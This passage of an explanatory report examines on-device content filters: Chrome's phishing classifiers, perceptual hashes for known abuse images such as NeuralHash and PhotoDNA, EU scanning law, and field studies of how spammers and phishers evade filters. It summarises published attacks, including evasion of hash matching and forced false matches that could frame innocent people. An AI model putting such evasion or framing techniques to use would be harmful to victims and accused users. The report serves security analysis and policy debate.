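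Rubery's account also makes the low detection rates harder to excuse. A filter that shows warnings directly may have to miss many phishing pages to avoid false alarms. A first stage can flag pages much more freely, because the server will discard its false alarms. A 14% detection rate is therefore very poor for a model that Google says it designed for high recall.

The image classifier may make up some of the difference, but no published study seems to have measured its recall on an ordinary sample of phishing pages. Dai found that on imitations of the login pages of three American banks, the older classifier's score passed its threshold but none of the visual scores did. He tested only a handful of pages, though, and perhaps none of the 18 categories covers those banks. Rubery said he didn't know what the categories represent.

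### Chrome's language model for scam pages

Google has since added a third on-device model. The Hacker News (2025) reported in May that Chrome 137 on desktop would use Gemini Nano, a language model small enough to run on the user's machine. According to Google's *How we’re using AI to combat the latest scams*, the model protects users who have chosen Enhanced Protection, Safe Browsing's stricter setting. Google first used it against tech support scams, in which a page typically claims that the computer is infected and urges the visitor to call for help.

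Chrome divides the work in the same way with the new model. As PPC Land describes the process, Chrome first looks for behaviour typical of these scams, such as an attempt to take control of the keyboard. If it finds any, it gives the page's content to Gemini Nano, which extracts signals such as the page's apparent purpose. Chrome sends these to Safe Browsing, which makes the final decision. Google, like Lawrence, says the process starts on the device because scam sites may show security crawlers something different from what they show real users.

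These accounts date from 2025 but are the best available guide to how Chrome works in 2026. On desktop computers, up to three on-device models check for suspicious pages, and a server determines whether to warn the user. A language model that assesses a page's purpose may be harder to evade than a list of phrases. However, it only examines pages that show initial warning signs, so attackers can target either the initial on-device check or the language model. No published study appears to have tested either stage against deliberate evasion.

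Microsoft chose a different design for its Edge browser, which gained a detector for the same kind of scam in 2025. According to Lawrence, Edge interrupts the page as soon as the on-device detector recognises an attack, then lets the user report the site. This is faster and works for sites that no server has examined, but the on-device model must avoid false alarms without a server's help.

A phisher can change a page's wording and appearance but still needs the victim's password, so some checks detect what the attacker can't leave out. Google built a browser extension for its employees that raised an alarm when anyone typed their Google password into a page that didn't belong to Google, and later added a similar feature to Chrome. The disadvantage, as Lawrence acknowledges, is that the first victim has already typed the password when the alarm goes off.

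### Could the device do the whole job?

*PhishLang*, a 2026 paper by Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, presented a phishing detector that classifies pages entirely on the user's computer. The detector is a browser extension that reads the parts of a page's code that contain its message or make it work, such as headings, forms, links and scripts, and ignores the page's appearance. MobileBERT, a small language model with 25 million parameters, then classifies the page based on that code. On a cheap computer with 2 gigabytes of memory, it used about 89 megabytes and typically took 0.73 seconds.

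A detector with no server to correct it must produce very few false alarms. Over three and a half months, the researchers ran the model on 42.7 million newly registered domains, and it flagged 25,796 sites. They checked 2,500 of these by hand and found that 112, or about 4.5%, were not phishing. If that sample is representative, the model wrongly flagged about 1,160 sites, or fewer than 3 in every 100,000 domains it scanned. That rate is very low, although new domains aren't a typical sample of the pages people visit.

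To compare the extension with commercial products, the researchers created 500 disarmed phishing sites, 400 of which used a technique to avoid detection. PhishLang caught 457 of them (91.4%) immediately. Safe Browsing's Enhanced Protection caught 221 (44.2%), and its detection rate rose to 67.2% over the next seven days. Chrome's on-device component alone caught 77 (15.4%), although the paper's figures for the separate types of site add up to only 72 (14.4%). Both rates are close to the 14% that Pourmohamad and colleagues had measured.

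The gap between 15.4% and 44.2% also bears on Rubery's explanation. If Safe Browsing only confirmed what the on-device models sent it, Enhanced Protection could not have caught more sites than those models did. It probably found the others in different ways, such as by checking their addresses in real time, so a page that gets past the on-device models could still be caught. The paper doesn't make clear whether the test of the on-device component included the image classifier. If it didn't, this inference is weaker.

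The comparison somewhat favours PhishLang. Its developers built the test sites themselves, using the same categories of evasion they had studied while improving the model. Nobody advertised the sites by email or on social media, so the commercial services had fewer chances to notice them. The researchers chose the brands to imitate from a January 2024 ranking, so the test may well predate Chrome's use of Gemini Nano.

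Saha Roy and Nilizadeh did more than most developers to test their detector against deliberate evasion. They took 15 of 16 known ways to change a page's code without affecting how it looks or works, leaving out one that was irrelevant to their model, and used a program to search for the most effective combination for each of 6,725 phishing pages. The model misclassified 899 of the altered pages, or 13%. The researchers then changed how the extension reads a page, for example by making it ignore elements that visitors can't see. This reduces the mismatch between code and appearance that attackers had exploited in 2016 and 2020. They also retrained the model on altered pages. After these changes, it misclassified 91, or 1.4%.

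However, the program had only 35 queries per page, far fewer than the 225 that the attack on the commercial nudity detector typically needed. It could also try only the 15 kinds of change that the researchers had prepared for. Lawrence mentions another, putting the page's words into a picture, which would cause problems for any detector that reads only text.

Saha Roy and Nilizadeh argue that real attackers rarely tailor their pages to a single detector and prefer changes that work against many. That is plausible for a browser extension with few users. But if Chrome adopted the same model, a phisher who defeated it could reach billions of people. The developers have also published the code and the extension, so anyone can study them.

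## What changes when a match is reported to someone else?

When Chrome's phishing filter makes a mistake, the user sees a needless warning or misses a useful one. An innocent person falsely reported for child sexual abuse material can lose their online accounts and face a police investigation. The planned British law doesn't involve reporting users, but Apple designed a system in 2021 that would have reported them, and the EU institutions have been arguing since 2022 about detecting abuse material.

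### Matching a list of known pictures

Reporting systems mostly look for copies of pictures that the police or a child-protection organisation has already identified as illegal. They compare hashes, which are short fingerprints of files, so nobody has to distribute the pictures. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so resaving a picture would defeat it. A perceptual hash is meant to stay nearly the same when somebody resizes or recompresses the picture.

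One of the simplest perceptual hashes, aHash, shrinks a picture to 8 by 8 grey squares and works out their average brightness. It records a 1 for each square that is brighter than the average and a 0 for each of the others, which gives 64 bits. Recompression hardly affects such large squares, and brightening the whole picture raises the average along with the squares, so most of the bits stay the same. To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions at which their hashes differ. If *h*(*x*) is the hash of picture *x* and *d* is the number of differences, the system flags *x* when

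*d*(*h*(*x*), *h*(*xᵢ*)) ≤ *T*

for at least one picture *xᵢ* on the list. Raising *T* makes the system flag more pictures, whereas raising a classifier's score threshold makes it flag fewer.

A classifier sorts pictures by what they show, so it can flag one that nobody has seen before. Matching against a list of known abuse images can't find new ones, but a person has already examined everything on the list, and the software only has to decide whether two pictures are the same. A parent's photograph of a toddler in the bath might set off a nudity classifier, but there is no particular reason for it to match a listed picture. When a list does produce a false match, the picture may show anything, so a human reviewer can often dismiss it at a glance.

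### Apple's 2021 proposal

Apple planned to have iPhones check photos before uploading them to iCloud Photos, its online storage service. The phone would calculate a 96-bit hash of each photo using a neural network called NeuralHash, then compare it with hashes from child-safety organisations such as NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for reports of abuse material. It would then upload the photo with an encrypted voucher containing the result.

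Apple could not open any voucher until an account had reached a minimum number of matches, which it expected to set at 30. It used threshold secret sharing, which splits a key into shares so that too few of them reveal nothing about it. For example, suppose the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. One point on the line isn't enough to find the key, but two are. If each match instead supplies one point on a curve that takes 30 points to determine, finding the key takes 30 matches.

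Above that number, Apple's server would check the matching pictures with a second perceptual hash to weed out any that had been altered to match NeuralHash. A human reviewer would look at the remaining pictures, and Apple would report the account only if the reviewer confirmed the match. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year.

Critics were more worried about who would control the list. Apple promised to refuse government requests to add other kinds of picture, and later said it would flag only pictures supplied by clearinghouses in several countries, according to ITPro's *More than 90 global privacy groups urge Apple to abandon CSAM surveillance*. The more than 90 groups still warned that Apple would be laying the foundation for worldwide censorship and surveillance. Apple postponed the system, then abandoned it in December 2022.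 According to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, NeuralHash is still on all Apple devices, for a purpose Apple hasn't disclosed.

### Illegal pictures that no longer match

During that dispute, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye of Imperial College London tested how easily someone could get a listed picture past a scanner on the device. Their paper, *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021), examined five perceptual hashing algorithms, including Facebook's PDQ, using everyday pictures in place of illegal ones. The attacker had black-box access and could hash any picture as often as needed, which is realistic when the scanner runs on the attacker's own phone.

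More than 99.9% of the altered pictures escaped detection while still showing the same thing. In 10,000 attempts on each algorithm, the only failure was one picture with aHash. The alterations also varied so much between attempts that adding altered copies to the list would not have helped. The team decided not to publish its software, Brogan reports in *Proposed illegal image detectors on devices are ‘easily fooled’*.

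The obvious response is to loosen the threshold so that less similar pictures also count as matches. Jain and colleagues estimated how many innocent pictures this would flag on WhatsApp each day, assuming a list of 100,000 pictures and the 4.5 billion images that users shared daily in 2017:

| Algorithm | Strictest threshold | Middle threshold | Loosest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 1 million | 130 million | 1.6 billion |
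| pHash | 2 million | 104 million | 3.3 billion |
| dHash | 3 million | 106 million | 796 million |
| pHash with unrounded values | 18 million | 179 million | 660 million |
| aHash | 175 million | 496 million | 1.1 billion |

Even the loosest thresholds did not stop the attack, although the alterations had to be larger. A longer list also makes false matches more common, since each picture has more chances to resemble something on it. At PDQ's strictest threshold, increasing the list from 100,000 to 500,000 pictures raised the false-positive rate from about 0.02% to 0.11%. NCMEC's list was much longer, with 47.2 million entries.

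Jain and colleagues also considered whether requiring a minimum number of matches, as in Apple's design, would solve the problem. In their model, every user shares 1,000 pictures, and an offender's include 100 illegal ones, all altered. The offender was about as likely as an innocent user to reach any given number of matches, because the altered pictures matched the list about as rarely as innocent ones did. The model doesn't cover offenders who share known pictures unaltered, who would still be caught and may be numerous.

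NeuralHash was not among the five algorithms, and the evidence on the most widely used systems is mixed. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* found that NeuralHash, PDQ and Microsoft's PhotoDNA withstood evasion fairly well. But in March 2026, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel reported success rates at or near 100% against PhotoDNA, in seconds or minutes on a laptop, in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of their attacks work on the version now in use.

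### Innocent pictures that match

The same researchers could also make a harmless picture match an unrelated one on the list. Struppek and colleagues had already done this to NeuralHash in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021), forcing a match for about 90% of the pictures they tried. Most of the altered pictures had patches of odd colour, sometimes conspicuous but often hardly noticeable. Struppek's team warned that someone could use the technique against the company running the scanner or to have political opponents persecuted.

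Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also found that unrelated pictures sometimes match even though nobody has altered them. If a 96-bit hash spread pictures evenly over all its possible values, you would expect to hash about 2^48 pictures, or 281 trillion, before two matched. They found several matches among about 65,000 photographs of faces. For PhotoDNA, they found near-matches between unrelated pictures after hashing 25,000 to 131,000 images, depending on the threshold. Apple reproduced all their results and told them it was looking for solutions.

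This finding doesn't translate to one false report per 65,000 phones, because a match between any two of the 65,000 pictures counted, which allowed about 2.1 billion pairs, whereas a scanner only compares the owner's pictures with those on the list. The pictures were also all celebrity faces, which resemble each other more than the mixture on a typical phone does. Still, the finding makes the published accuracy figures hard to trust. The European Commission has put PhotoDNA's false-positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced that figure to a 2019 report by one of PhotoDNA's developers, but the report doesn't explain how it was obtained.

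### Would Apple's safeguards have been enough?

The minimum of 30 matches would have been very effective against accidental matches. Suppose that one in two billion pairs of unrelated portraits matches by chance, and that a phone with 1,000 portraits checks them against a list of a million. That makes a billion comparisons, so the average phone has half a false match, and about 39% of phones have at least one. If the matches are independent, the chance that a phone has 30 or more is less than 1 in 10^41. But they may not be independent. A burst of 40 nearly identical portraits may share one hash, so if one of them matches, all 40 do, unless the system counts near-copies only once.

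The minimum protects much less against a deliberate attack. Someone who can make one harmless picture match can make 30, and can test each one privately before sending it. The attacker needs hashes that are on the list, which Apple planned to keep encrypted. But anyone who has a known abuse image can calculate its hash, and lists can leak. The pictures must also reach the victim's cloud storage, which is easiest when a messaging app saves incoming pictures automatically.

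Apple's second hash would have been a better defence because it would have run on a server, where attackers could not test pictures against it. A picture made only to match NeuralHash would probably have failed that check. An attacker who knew or guessed the second algorithm could try to match both hashes. That should be harder, and the attacks described here each dealt with one hash at a time. The second algorithm might not have stayed secret, though. Microsoft never published PhotoDNA's algorithm, but researchers now have a full mathematical description of a function that gave identical results on a large set of test pictures.

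A human reviewer would have rejected a picture of a dog immediately, whatever its hash. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) describes a more difficult case, in which attackers alter borderline adult pornography to match leaked PhotoDNA hashes and upload it in bulk to overwhelm NCMEC's reporting system. Reviewers could not always tell whether the person shown was an adult. Safeguards against false matches do not help if the attacker sends the victim real abuse images, because the match is correct. Human review can prevent a false accusation, but the reviewer still looks at somebody's private pictures.

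The safeguards would therefore have made a false report to the police unlikely, especially for obviously innocent pictures. None of them was designed to prevent evasion, and they would have done little to stop it.

This difference matters because evasion and false matches harm different people. If an offender gets an altered picture past the scanner, the picture circulates as it would have without one, so the scanner has made nobody worse off. A false match harms someone whom nobody would have suspected without the scanner. Loosening the threshold to catch more offenders harms more of these people and gives reviewers more work. If a reviewer needs 10 seconds per picture, the million false matches a day at PDQ's strictest threshold would keep about 350 people busy for eight hours. The middle threshold would require 45,000 people, and genuine cases would wait in the same queue.

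### The case for scanning and the case against it

Child-protection bodies emphasise the harm to victims. In *Separating fact from fiction*, Sexton (2026), the technology chief of the Internet Watch Foundation, points out that a child is victimised again each time somebody uploads an abuse image, and some of these images have circulated for decades. He argues that human moderators cannot deal with the scale of this material, and that hash matching is a long-established tool that antivirus programs also use. He accepts that no single method is perfect and calls for several layers of protection, human oversight and robust redress for people wrongly flagged. The head of Europol, the EU's police agency, also expressed grave concern when voluntary scanning was about to lose its legal basis in the EU in March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into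 online child sexual abuse*.

The comparison with antivirus software only partly works. Sexton says that if two signatures match, the underlying files match. In practice, this is true of modern cryptographic hashes but not of perceptual ones. He also says that PhotoDNA can recognise pictures modified to evade it, but the results of Deryck and colleagues contradict this for skilled attackers.

The best evidence on this side is companies' many years of experience with PhotoDNA. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection wrote in a 2023 reply to critical academics that people had predicted a flood of false positives from PhotoDNA too, and that it "has never materialized". This is useful evidence about accidental errors on servers, but weaker evidence about a scanner on every phone, which attackers could study at home, and about people who cause false matches on purpose.

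*Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a widely cited paper by cryptographers and security specialists, argued that anyone with access to a scanning model can alter virtually any content to escape detection, and that an attacker could also tamper with the model or the list of hashes. It also likened scanning on users' devices to bulk interception. Users can't check whether a list of hashes includes other material, such as political pictures.

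On 1 December 2026, 594 scientists repeated the technical warnings in an open letter to the EU institutions, according to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal*. They want scanning limited to suspects identified by a judicial authority. They also oppose scanning for new abuse images and for grooming, where an adult approaches a child online for sexual purposes. They say nobody can build a detector for this with an error rate below a few percent. Hannah Swirsky of the Internet Watch Foundation had argued in July that limiting detection to individual suspects would be a mistake given the scale of the problem, according to TechRadar's *Over 600 scientists urge EU lawmakers to halt private message scanning*.

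Both sides accept that detectors make mistakes, but they disagree about whether those mistakes are tolerable when a system checks everyone. The security researchers have the stronger case against scanning on devices, because it gives attackers a copy of the detector to practise on while careful offenders escape anyway. Their technical results are less decisive against matching known pictures on a server, where the operator can keep part of the system secret and watch for attacks.

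### EU law in December 2026

EU law currently allows providers of messaging and webmail services to look for abuse material but doesn't oblige them to. They need an exemption because the EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications. An earlier exemption expired on 3 April 2026. In July, most members of the European Parliament who voted wanted to reject a replacement, but they fell short of the 360 votes required, according to Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* (2026). Parliament amended the text instead, and the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26* (2026) shows that the member states approved the amendments on 23 July. The new exemption applies until 3 April 2028.

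The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) excludes communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" cover messages that the phone has not yet encrypted, so a provider can't use the law's exemption to scan encrypted chats on the user's device. The law covers communications services, so it doesn't settle whether a company could check photos on their way to cloud storage, as Apple proposed.

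Providers must minimize errors, correct them without delay, give users a way to complain and publish their false-positive figures. The first reports are due in early 2027, about six months after the law took effect, and may show how often these systems are wrong in practice.

The law explicitly requires a person to confirm a case before the provider reports it only if the case involves suspected grooming or a picture not previously identified as abuse material. Matches with known pictures are subject only to a general duty of human oversight, although Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* described confirmation as a requirement for all cases. An induced match looks exactly like a match with a known picture, so the explicit requirement doesn't cover it. Apple's abandoned design was stricter because a person would have checked every case.

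The permanent law is still under negotiation. The Commission's May 2022 proposal would have let authorities order providers to scan, including in encrypted services. In November 2025, the member states agreed on a position that dropped mandatory detection, according to Reuters' *EU states back away from forcing Big Tech to detect and remove* (2025). Leaked records published in Meister's *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (2026) show that by June 2026 the negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted content.

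They still disagree on all the other relevant points. Parliament wants searches to target particular users, with a judge's approval, and to cover only known pictures. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November shows that at least nine member states favour letting providers search for new pictures and grooming as well. The next round of talks is due on 8 December. If it fails, the temporary exemption remains in force until April 2028.

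## What do real spammers and phishers do?

Researchers defeated Chrome's classifiers and several perceptual hashes by calculating or searching for changes that would alter the result. The most efficient attacks use the model's gradient. Many people who run filters professionally doubt that criminals put in this much effort. At a 2022 seminar on the security of machine learning, people from industry repeatedly remarked that "real attackers guess". If they are right, a vendor that prepares mainly for calculated attacks may neglect the ones it will face.

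### From image spam to disguised pornography

In the mid-2000s, spammers got their words past email filters by putting them in a picture. Filter makers added text recognition to extract the words. Spammers then warped the letters, scattered specks and lines over them and put coloured patterns behind them, which confused the software but left the message readable to people. They also varied each copy a little, so a fingerprint of one copy didn't match the next. Spammers needed only a rough idea of how the filter worked, and they did this years before Goodfellow and colleagues published their gradient method.

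*Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) studied a later version of this trade, in which the picture itself is the forbidden content. Advertisers of pornographic apps and websites posted explicit pictures with a link, an account name or a QR code on Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, two Chinese platforms that ban such material. Among about 4 million images from 2018, the researchers found 4,353 (about one in 930) that the advertisers had altered to get past filters.

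The alterations were easy to see. Almost half of the pictures had added noise, about a third had something covering part of the body, and others were rotated or blurred. Four widely used nudity detectors, including Google's, each caught between 28.5% and 39.7% of the pictures, and 35.6% got past all four. These figures understate how well the detectors worked, because the researchers included only pictures that at least one of the four had missed.

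Yuan and colleagues also looked for pictures with almost imperceptible changes that got past all four detectors, and found none. To check that their search tool hadn't missed such pictures, they made 200 by calculating changes against a detector that Yahoo had published. Yahoo's detector missed all 200, but the search tool found 196. This is the best evidence that real spammers were not using gradients, at least on those platforms in 2018. However, the spammers had to get past the platforms' own moderation and presumably couldn't download the models behind it, so the finding is weaker evidence of what they would do with a copy of the exact filter.

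### Phishing pages that got past a commercial detector

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for similar evidence about phishing. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, so experts had to sort them by hand.

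Apruzzese and colleagues released screenshots of 100 pages that had evaded a detector. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data, so they may have confused it unintentionally. The deliberate tricks the researchers identified were decades old, such as stretching a logo or changing the style of a company's name. They found no sign that attackers had used gradients, but they concede in their conference poster that real attackers may use them without anyone being able to prove it.

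A sample of pages that a phishing detector scored with middling confidence can show that simple tricks work, but it could easily miss sophisticated ones, so the evidence is weaker than it first appears. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that compares a page's appearance with the websites of well-known brands. It treats the page as phishing if its confidence that the page imitates a brand is high, treats it as harmless if its confidence is low, and sends anything in between to a human. A phisher who successfully calculated changes to fool the detector would get a low score, so nobody would inspect the page.

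Most of the pages that Draganovic and colleagues received from a security company were also poorly made. They showed 126 people some of these pages, both crude and convincing, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Most participants easily recognised some of the fakes, but the best ones fooled nearly everyone, including IT experts. A count of evasions can therefore exaggerate the harm, because a page that fools the detector still has to fool a person. People can't provide the same protection when a nudity filter fails, because they have to see the picture to recognise it.

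*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, repeats Apruzzese's finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. The reasons it gives are that outsiders have no access to a deployed detector's gradients and that these detectors aren't designed to answer outsiders' queries. Neither reason applies to a filter on the attacker's own phone.

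Attackers can also work without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an adversary who makes random changes and keeps those that work best, in an otherwise similar attack. This takes more tries than using gradients, but each try takes little effort on a phone. For an on-device filter, whether criminals can test their pictures therefore matters more than whether they know the mathematics.

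### How well do classifiers cope with crude changes?

Google's moderation staff and researchers built a benchmark from the kinds of alteration they had seen people use against the company's image filters. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2023) defines 22 kinds, which change colours, distort shapes, overlay patterns or blend the picture with another one. The team tuned each kind to confuse one strong network as much as possible, then checked 50 examples of it by eye. If more than two were unrecognisable, they chose a milder version.

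They applied the alterations to ordinary photographs in 16 categories, such as dogs and birds. Developers may train a network on 19 of the 22 kinds of alteration, and the other three are only for testing. The table's last column counts a photograph only if the network recognised it under all three test alterations. None of the four networks had trained on any of the 22 kinds.

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Correct under all three test alterations |
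|---|---|---|
| Inception ResNet V2 | 97.0% | 8.4% |
| Big Transfer (largest version) | 97.8% | 22.7% |
| ConvNeXt (largest version) | 98.8% | 53.4% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B8) | 99.1% | 61.9% |

The networks are almost equally good on unaltered photographs but differ widely on altered ones. An attacker also gains from trying more than one alteration. The three alterations fooled the vision transformer on 13.4%, 10.7% and 28.5% of the photographs, but at least one of them worked on 38.1% (last column).

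Training on known alterations helped a great deal against those same alterations. After training on all 19 kinds, ResNet50, a mid-sized network, recognised between 80.6% and 93.7% of the photographs, depending on the kind. On the three unseen kinds, it recognised only 22.1% to 36.1%, and it recognised just 5.4% of the photographs under all three. One of the unseen kinds combined two that the network had trained on. The network scored 82.7% and 83.9% on those two separately, but 34.7% on the combination. Even if a vendor adds each newly discovered trick to the training data, attackers may therefore only need to combine old ones.

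Larger networks of the same type were generally more robust, but a filter that runs on a phone has to be small. Stimberg and colleagues also found that training a network to withstand imperceptible changes made it worse at recognising the crudely altered photographs. A vendor could therefore improve a filter's results in the usual academic test while making the filter easier for ordinary spammers to evade.

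The exact percentages don't carry over to a nudity filter. Confusing a dog with a bird counts as an error in the benchmark, but a nudity filter would correctly pass both. In another respect the test was easier than reality, because the researchers drew the exact settings for each photograph at random, whereas an attacker with a copy of the filter could search for the most damaging ones. The researchers did tune the alterations against the largest Big Transfer network, which may have lowered that network's results in the table.

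### Visual phishing detectors on 451,514 real pages

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested seven published phishing detectors on real phishing pages. They collected pages reported to an industry group between July 2021 and July 2023, removed error pages and limited near-identical ones. This left 451,514 pages that imitated 270 brands.

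The detectors compare a page's logo, or a screenshot of the whole page, with a reference list of brands. All seven did worse than their developers had reported, and Ji and colleagues put the overall loss at 20.7%. The table gives the results for six of them after the researchers updated the reference lists.

| Detector | What it compares | Caught, brands on the list | Caught, all brands | Harmless pages flagged |
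|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishpedia | Logo | 88.0% | 70.5% | 16.2% |
| Involution | Logo | 84.8% | 66.7% | 4.0% |
| PhishIntention | Logo, plus a check for a login form | 66.2% | 52.7% | 0% |
| VisualPhishNet | Screenshot | 40.6% | 41.3% | 13.5% |
| EMD | Screenshot | 31.3% | 30.3% | 26.4% |
| PhishZoo | Logo within a screenshot | 86.4% | 86.3% | 93.9% |

PhishZoo's high detection rate is not useful because it flagged almost every page. The seventh detector, DynaPhish, flagged no harmless pages but caught only 22.0% of a smaller sample of phishing pages. The false-alarm rates are less precise than they look because the 2,500 harmless screenshots came from only 100 websites, each captured once a month for 25 months. A detector that misjudged the same 16 sites every month would have a false-alarm rate of 16%.

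To find out why pages got through, the researchers examined 1,000 missed pages for each of six detectors. In Phishpedia's sample, 736 pages differed visibly from the genuine brand. The most common difference was an outdated logo, on 194 pages. Another 157 had a different background behind the logo, and 88 had no logo. Some phishers no doubt made such changes to avoid detection, but an outdated logo may only mean the phisher reused an old template. A vendor can fix many of these cases without knowing the phisher's intention.

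The other 264 pages had logos that looked right. Ji and colleagues suggest that some phishers may be subtly altering logos to stay below the threshold. They point to convincing logos that scored below it, and to a fake Facebook logo with changes that people would hardly notice in areas that could affect the detector. This is only a hint, because any good imitation that a detector narrowly misses will score a little below the threshold, whatever the reason.

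Ji and colleagues then themselves altered the logos of 110 brands and paired the altered pages with lookalike web addresses. The table shows how many of these pages two of the detectors caught.

| Change to the logo | Phishpedia | PhishIntention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 23.9% |
| Nearly imperceptible, average of five methods | 58.8% | 21.0% |
| Visible, average of 13 kinds | 53.0% | 18.6% |
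| Different colours | 17.9% | 12.3% |
| Logo removed | 11.4% | 0.8% |

Visible changes did more damage than imperceptible ones. The averages understate the difference because they include visible changes that had almost no effect, and a phisher would choose one that works. However, the researchers calculated the imperceptible changes on one model and tested them on others. When Miao and colleagues calculated changes on Chrome's own image classifier, all 135 pages got past it. Imperceptible changes could therefore do more damage than visible ones to a filter that attackers can copy.

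A page without a logo may also fool fewer people. The researchers checked 500 altered images by hand but didn't test them on users, so the table can't show which change would help phishers steal the most passwords.

### The cheapest way past the filter

A criminal who wants to make money has no reason to use a better attack than necessary. If preparing an attack costs *F*, sending each message costs *c*, the attacker sends *N* messages and a share *p* of them get through, then

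cost per delivered message = (*F*/*N* + *c*) / *p*

A calculated attack can cost less per delivered message than crude alterations if the spammer sends enough messages. Suppose that crude alterations cost $50 to prepare and get 35% of messages through, while a calculated attack costs $5,000 and gets them all through. Sending costs one cent per message either way. For 1,000 messages, the crude method costs about 17 cents per delivered message and the calculated one about $5. For a million, the crude method costs 2.9 cents and the calculated one 1.5 cents. With these invented figures, the two methods break even at about 260,000 messages. An attack on a filter that runs on hundreds of millions of phones could easily exceed that number.

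The crude method takes especially little effort when attackers can reuse their material. The largest campaign that Yuan and colleagues found used 1,314 accounts to post 1,325 pictures, of which 1,238 were variants of a single image. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts involved across all the campaigns. The spammers could evidently tolerate losing accounts, so they had little reason to perfect each picture.

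Skilled labour can cost more than computing. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a practitioner who said the expensive part of cybercrime was engineering a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious signature, not optimising an adversarial example. They also examined a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors. The winning team needed the fewest queries, 320, but submitted last. The team that submitted first used 608 queries and came third. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. A phisher in a hurry might prefer the faster team's approach.

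A server operator can make every route of attack harder by adding other checks. Facebook's spam detection, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, has several layers, and the first ones are designed to stop attacks that rely on many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The verdict also comes after a delay, so a spammer may not know what caused a post to be flagged. An on-device filter that immediately blurs a picture provides much clearer feedback.

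The easiest approach may be to avoid the classifier. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,551 malicious messages that had passed every filter at five companies over ten months. The phishers had put considerable effort into their attacks, but mostly outside the page itself. They registered many sites weeks in advance, because security products treat new ones as suspicious, and used bot-detection services to keep automated inspectors away from the phishing page. Recipients had reported all of these messages, so the study doesn't include any that fooled everyone who received them.

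Phishers also increasingly sent QR codes. A victim who scans one with a personal phone is typically no longer protected by the company's defences, and a classifier in the phone's browser may be one of the few checks left. The security site Securelist (2025) described QR codes as the main trend in phishing through PDF attachments. In 2026, IRONSCALES's *Best of the Worst* reported a QR code in a PDF that led to a page with the victim's username already filled in, and a phishing message that arrived as a genuine Google Drive notification. Both sources come from security vendors and describe selected cases, so they show that phishers use these methods but not how often.

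The same reasoning applies to nudity filters. If a messaging app checks pictures but not other files, sending the picture as a file is easier than altering it. Siddiqui pointed out this gap in Android's possible Photo Picker check. A filter that covers the whole screen blocks more of these workarounds, but people can still use another device. None of the field studies here followed teenagers or other people trying to get around a filter on their own phones, so there is much less evidence about them than about spammers.

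Stricter enforcement can also make evasion more worthwhile. Yuan and colleagues found only six disguised advertisements among 80,000 images from popular tweets, or about one in 13,000. They attributed the much higher rate on the Chinese platforms to stricter censorship, which gives advertisers a reason to disguise their pictures. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that a vendor can't assume evasion will stay at the same level when an optional filter becomes compulsory.

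### Has AI made the sophisticated route cheap?

The clearest field evidence so far concerns AI that helps phishers persuade people. According to the security company Phishing Tackle, researchers in Germany and France built a system that takes an email address, searches the web for information about its owner and writes a personalised phishing message. They sent messages to 7,700 people as part of a university's training programme. The personalised messages had nearly three times the click rate of generic ones and cost about three US cents each.

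That result doesn't show that AI has made image classifiers easier to evade. AI may even reduce the need to evade them, since a persuasive message can lead the victim to another channel. But AI could also lower the engineering costs that the practitioner described. AI agents can already break some published defences, and a criminal could use similar agents to build and maintain an attack tool. Once somebody has built such a tool, others can use it without understanding how it works. In the invented example above, reducing the preparation cost from $5,000 to $500 would lower the break-even point from about 260,000 messages to about 19,000.

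The field studies don't yet show attackers computing gradients to defeat filters. But most of their data predate today's AI agents, and their methods could miss a successful attack of this kind. The claim that real attackers don't compute gradients therefore fits the evidence from 2018 and 2022, but it is a poor basis for designing a filter that will be in use for years.

For now, a vendor should first look for apps, file types and channels that the filter doesn't cover, because attackers need the least skill to exploit them. Next, it should test crude alterations, including combinations of them and kinds absent from the model's training data. Calculated attacks can come third for a small, optional filter whose users can dismiss its warnings. They should rank higher for a compulsory filter that is identical on millions of phones, because one skilled person can prepare an attack that others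 can reuse.

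## Can the classifier itself be made robust?

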